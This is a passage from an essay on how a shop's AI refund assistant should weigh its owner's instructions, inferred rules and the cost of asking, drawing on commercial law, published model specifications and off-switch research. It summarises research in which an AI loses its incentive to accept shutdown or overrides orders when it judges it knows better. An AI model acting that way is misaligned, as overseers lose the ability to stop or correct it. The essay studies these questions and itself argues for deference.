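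A court therefore puts express terms first only after it has tried to reconcile them with the conduct, and that attempt can change what the terms require. An assistant with the same freedom could reinterpret the owner's instructions. If she told it to refund everyone who bought a toaster this week, it might decide that she meant to exclude expensive toasters, because she has always refused refunds on expensive items. In *Nanakuli*, two companies argued about the reading and a jury decided. The assistant would choose the reading alone, so it should keep to her plain words and, if the result looks strange, ask her.

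Under section 1-303, a course of performance can also help to show that a party has waived or modified a term that conflicts with it. Suppose the owner asked for photos in January, then watched the assistant pay 30 refunds without photos and never objected. If she and the assistant were buyer and seller, a court might find that she had waived the requirement.

That would be a bad rule for the assistant to apply to itself. The law recognises waivers partly to protect a party that has relied on the other's conduct. A related section of the code usually lets someone withdraw a waiver for the future with reasonable notice, unless the other party's reliance would make that unjust. The assistant loses nothing if the owner goes back to requiring photos. It also caused the conduct by forgetting her instruction. If it could cite its own lapses as evidence of her consent, it could weaken any instruction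 by repeatedly failing to follow it. The 30 refunds are a good reason to ask whether she still wants photos.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models need to understand human intentions to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other "contextual evidence" should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A remembered preference therefore counts as evidence, which makes it close to advisory, while a separate chain of command determines which instructions apply.

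In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranked instructions in five levels. Two levels of OpenAI's own rules came first, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions and *guidelines*, which were defaults such as not swearing. A later instruction replaced an earlier one at the same level. A user's history could override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction could override anything higher. The model's own earlier messages had no authority by default, so a rule it had written for itself presumably had none either.

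A user's history could still be useful when an instruction looked like a mistake. OpenAI wanted the model to lean towards checking before it did anything costly if the instruction seemed to conflict with what the user otherwise appeared to want, or if the user might have left out a "not". If the owner told the assistant to refund 300 mixers when the shop had sold only three, the assistant should check for a typing error.

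Anthropic relies more on judgment than on levels. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask Claude to find the most plausible reading of what people want, including standards they might never mention, such as keeping to the programming language they are already using. But Claude shouldn't assume too much about what someone "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should still try to fix it the user's way. Claude should also treat instructions inside a document as information, not as commands, so it could hardly treat an entry in a refund log as a command.

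The two approaches differ most over whether a model should act on a good guess. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told models never to go beyond the range of actions agreed with the user, even when doing so seemed to be in the user's best interest. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules, but they think clear rules make most sense where mistakes are severe, where a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation.

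For a refund, the two approaches might lead to the same behaviour. Askell and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to fix one bug and presumably wants the whole program to work. Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. Similarly, the assistant could hold off on paying the refund and tell the owner that paying it might keep a regular customer.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for the chain of command. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. An assistant that followed last year's pattern over today's instruction would be doing something similar on a small scale, by choosing which of its owner's wishes counted. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents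 describe.

### The price of a question

Often there is no current instruction, and the assistant simply doubts that its rule fits. Suppose a customer returns an expensive coffee machine because a part was missing from the box. The assistant isn't sure whether the rule from entry 2 should cover this. Let $p$ be the chance that the rule gives the wrong answer, $L$ the loss if it does, and $c$ the cost of asking the owner. The assistant should follow the rule without asking when

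$$pL < c.$$

Suppose the chance of error is 5% and asking a question means a loss of 1. If the possible loss from an error is 10, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.5, so the assistant should go ahead. If the possible loss is 400, the expected loss is 20, so it should ask. Asking becomes the better choice once the possible loss exceeds 20.

The 5% doesn't come from the log, and the result depends heavily on it. In the kidney experiments, people departed from their usual answer to hard questions about one time in seven. At that rate, the assistant should ask before risking any loss above 7, including the loss of 10 that it would have risked at 5%.

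One answer can also settle several cases. If the assistant expects three more customers with the same problem, and a mistaken rule would be wrong for all four, the possible loss rises from 10 to 40. The expected loss then rises from 0.5 to 2, which makes asking one question worthwhile.

The downsides of asking include any harm from the delay, and they can grow with each question. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything automatically.

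The assistant can sometimes reduce the loss from a mistake instead of asking. In OpenAI's example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them so that the user can recover any it shouldn't have removed. The shop's assistant could offer to send the missing part, which costs little and doesn't prevent a refund later.

### When deferring pays

The cost test counts asking a question as a drawback. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used similar arithmetic to argue that a machine can have a positive incentive to let a person stop it. Their robot tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to either let it continue or switch it off.

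Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4.$$

A person who knows which kind of act it is will allow the good one and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9.$$

The robot gains 5 by deferring, which is the 10% chance of a bad act multiplied by the loss of 50 that the person prevents. More generally, if $U$ is the unknown value of the act, then

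$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

The left side is the value of deferring to a well-informed person, and the right side is the best the robot can do by itself.

If the robot is certain that the act is worth 10, the expected value is 10 whether it waits or not, so it will act at once if waiting has any drawback. It will do this even when its certainty is unjustified, which is a serious problem for inferred rules. The assistant might become certain because the owner's answers eliminated every other rule it had considered, or because it counted 90 of its own refusals as hers.

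The owner may also make mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth $9 - 14e$, which is better than acting at once if she is wrong less than about 36% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise found that whether a robot should defer depends on how uncertain it is compared with how often the person errs.

Careless approval is probably a bigger danger than random error. When Anthropic's paid testers saw a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. If the owner allowed every good act but stopped only 13.6% of bad ones, deferring would be worth about 4.7. After subtracting 1 for the question, deferring would be worth less than acting at once. The better remedy is to ask fewer, clearer questions, because an assistant that stopped asking would lose even this weak check.

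Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that obeys each order literally. But this depends on the robot having the right model of what people care about. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out a relevant feature tended to disobey too much, while one whose model included irrelevant features tended to obey too much, which did less damage. They suggested that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

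In the shop, the missing feature could again be fraud. If the owner refuses a refund on a cheap, damaged kettle because she recognises the customer as a fraudster, her order looks like a mistake, and an assistant that corrected her mistakes would pay the refund.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Carey showed that a similar error can remove a machine's reason to obey a command to shut down. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch argument, a machine helps a person pursue a goal that only the person knows. The machine has reason to obey a command to stop only if the command carries information about that goal. If a programming error means that every goal the machine treats as possible favours carrying on, the command gives it no reason to stop. Carey argued for systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, such as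 that one small, verified part of the software works correctly.

Later work found that an AI may have reason not to defer even to a rational person. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues showed that an AI with information the person lacks may do best by sometimes acting without deferring. For example, an assistant that has read a courier's report may expect the owner, who hasn't, to stop a refund she would want to pay if she had read it. Sending her the report would help, but Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make an AI defer less. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth added that an AI may not value learning what people want, or may not be sure of learning it from their choices.

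So the argument gives a good reason to keep an assistant uncertain about its rules, but it can't guarantee that the assistant will defer. Askell and colleagues instead ask Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning, because imperfect training may have left it with mistaken views. They say Claude should comply if Anthropic asks it to pause, and state any disagreement, because stopping is rarely harmful and people need to be able to make a model stop. The shop could follow Carey's advice more directly by putting the pause button in separate software that cuts off payments however confident the assistant is.

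### People who had no part in the record

The calculations so far include only the owner's gains and losses, but the customer also loses money if the assistant wrongly refuses a refund. Suppose a wrongful refusal would cost the owner 10 in goodwill and the customer 200. With a 5% chance of error, an assistant that counts only the owner's loss calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and refuses without asking. If it also counts the customer's loss, the expected loss is 10.5, so it asks first.

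Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to consider people other than the user, within limits. Askell and colleagues distinguish the people Claude acts for from those whose interests it should only consider. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent their interests. In 2025 OpenAI wanted its models to consider third parties' likely goals when interpreting instructions, and to prefer actions that caused them little disruption. Either position would support asking the shop's owner before refusing a doubtful case, though neither makes the shop's assistant the customer's advocate.

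Asking the owner doesn't help if she is the one treating the customer unfairly, so it also matters whose consent a rule needs. A rule about where the assistant files her receipts needs only her consent. So does her policy on discretionary refunds, because a shop may decide which favours to give. But she can't consent on a customer's behalf to a rule that denies a refund promised in the shop's published terms, or to one that turns people away because of their surnames. Kolt and colleagues, for example, want an AI system used in medical diagnosis to comply with anti-discrimination law whether or not that law formally applies to the system.

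Commercial law also limits whom a pattern of conduct can affect. A course of performance requires that the other party knew about the conduct and could object. In California, a usage of trade counts only if the parties work in that trade or know, or should know, about the usage. In West Virginia, a party offering evidence of a usage of trade must give the other side enough notice to prevent unfair surprise. A customer has no notice of a pattern in the owner's private log and no chance to object to it. The assistant can use the pattern to decide whether to grant a favour, but shouldn't cite it to deny her something she was otherwise due.

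Staff can also be people who had no part in the past decisions. If the owner opens a second branch, its manager hasn't accepted any of the owner's old decisions as policy. The owner can impose a rule on the branch, but the assistant shouldn't do this for her by widening the rule's scope.

Employees often follow rules that nobody has explained to them, and Askell and colleagues think Claude should generally do the same with instructions from a business. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should assume, as a new employee would, that there is a sensible reason, perhaps to avoid seeming to predict delays. Businesses get less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows. An inferred rule deserves less benefit of the doubt to begin with, because an odd pattern in a log may be an accident, whereas a business probably had a reason for giving an odd instruction.

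### A rule without exceptions

The people outside the record might still prefer a binding rule. Suppose the shop publishes a rule against refunds on undamaged items over £200, and the assistant applies it every time. Customers know before they buy whether they could return an item for a refund. Two people with identical kettles get the same answer, and neither can get a refund by telling a more persuasive story. The assistant also can't invent an exception to avoid a legitimate refund that would hurt the month's profits. These advantages are largest when many customers are trying to manipulate the assistant, one of the situations in which Askell and colleagues favour clear rules.

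Simple arithmetic also supports binding rules. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 requests and gives the wrong result in 50 of them, and all mistakes are equally harmful. An assistant that recognises 30 of the 50 and makes exceptions for them prevents 30 mistakes. But it also has to judge the 950 requests that the rule gets right. If it wrongly makes an exception in more than 30 of those, or about 3%, it does more harm than it would by always following the rule. The more accurate the rule, the more accurate the assistant has to be before it should make exceptions by itself. In the tests on trade-secrets cases, models misjudged relevant differences far more than 3% of the time.

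The main alternative is to require the assistant to give reasons. Before it departs from the rule, it must identify a relevant difference that is on a list the owner has approved, and record it. It must then treat that difference the same way for every later customer, which largely preserves equal treatment. If the shop publishes the list, customers can predict most exceptions.

Requiring a model to give reasons protects less well against self-serving exceptions. The reason it gives may not be the real one, so checking each reason separately could miss a bias that is obvious when someone looks at all the exceptions together. If 45 of last month's 50 exceptions saved the shop money, the owner should investigate even if every reason sounds sensible. Customers also need to see the reasons so they can dispute them, for example by replying to "item used" that the box was still sealed. They need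 to be able to reach a person who can change the decision, too.

The arithmetic changes if the assistant has to give the owner its reason and wait for her decision. Suppose each question costs 1 and she answers correctly. The assistant can ask about up to 300 of the 1,000 requests, including the same 30 mistakes, before the questions cost more than they save. That allows 270 false alarms, compared with 30 wrong exceptions when it decides alone. She would probably stop reading carefully long before the 300th question, so the assistant should still ask far fewer.

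The assistant does not need the owner's approval in advance for every exception. If a customer's £15 mug arrived broken and an inferred rule would prevent a refund, the assistant could pay it anyway, record the reason and let the owner check it later, provided she has allowed it to spend small sums this way. If the assistant wants to depart from a rule to refuse a refund the customer would normally get, a person should read the reason first, because the customer would lose money if the assistant were wrong.
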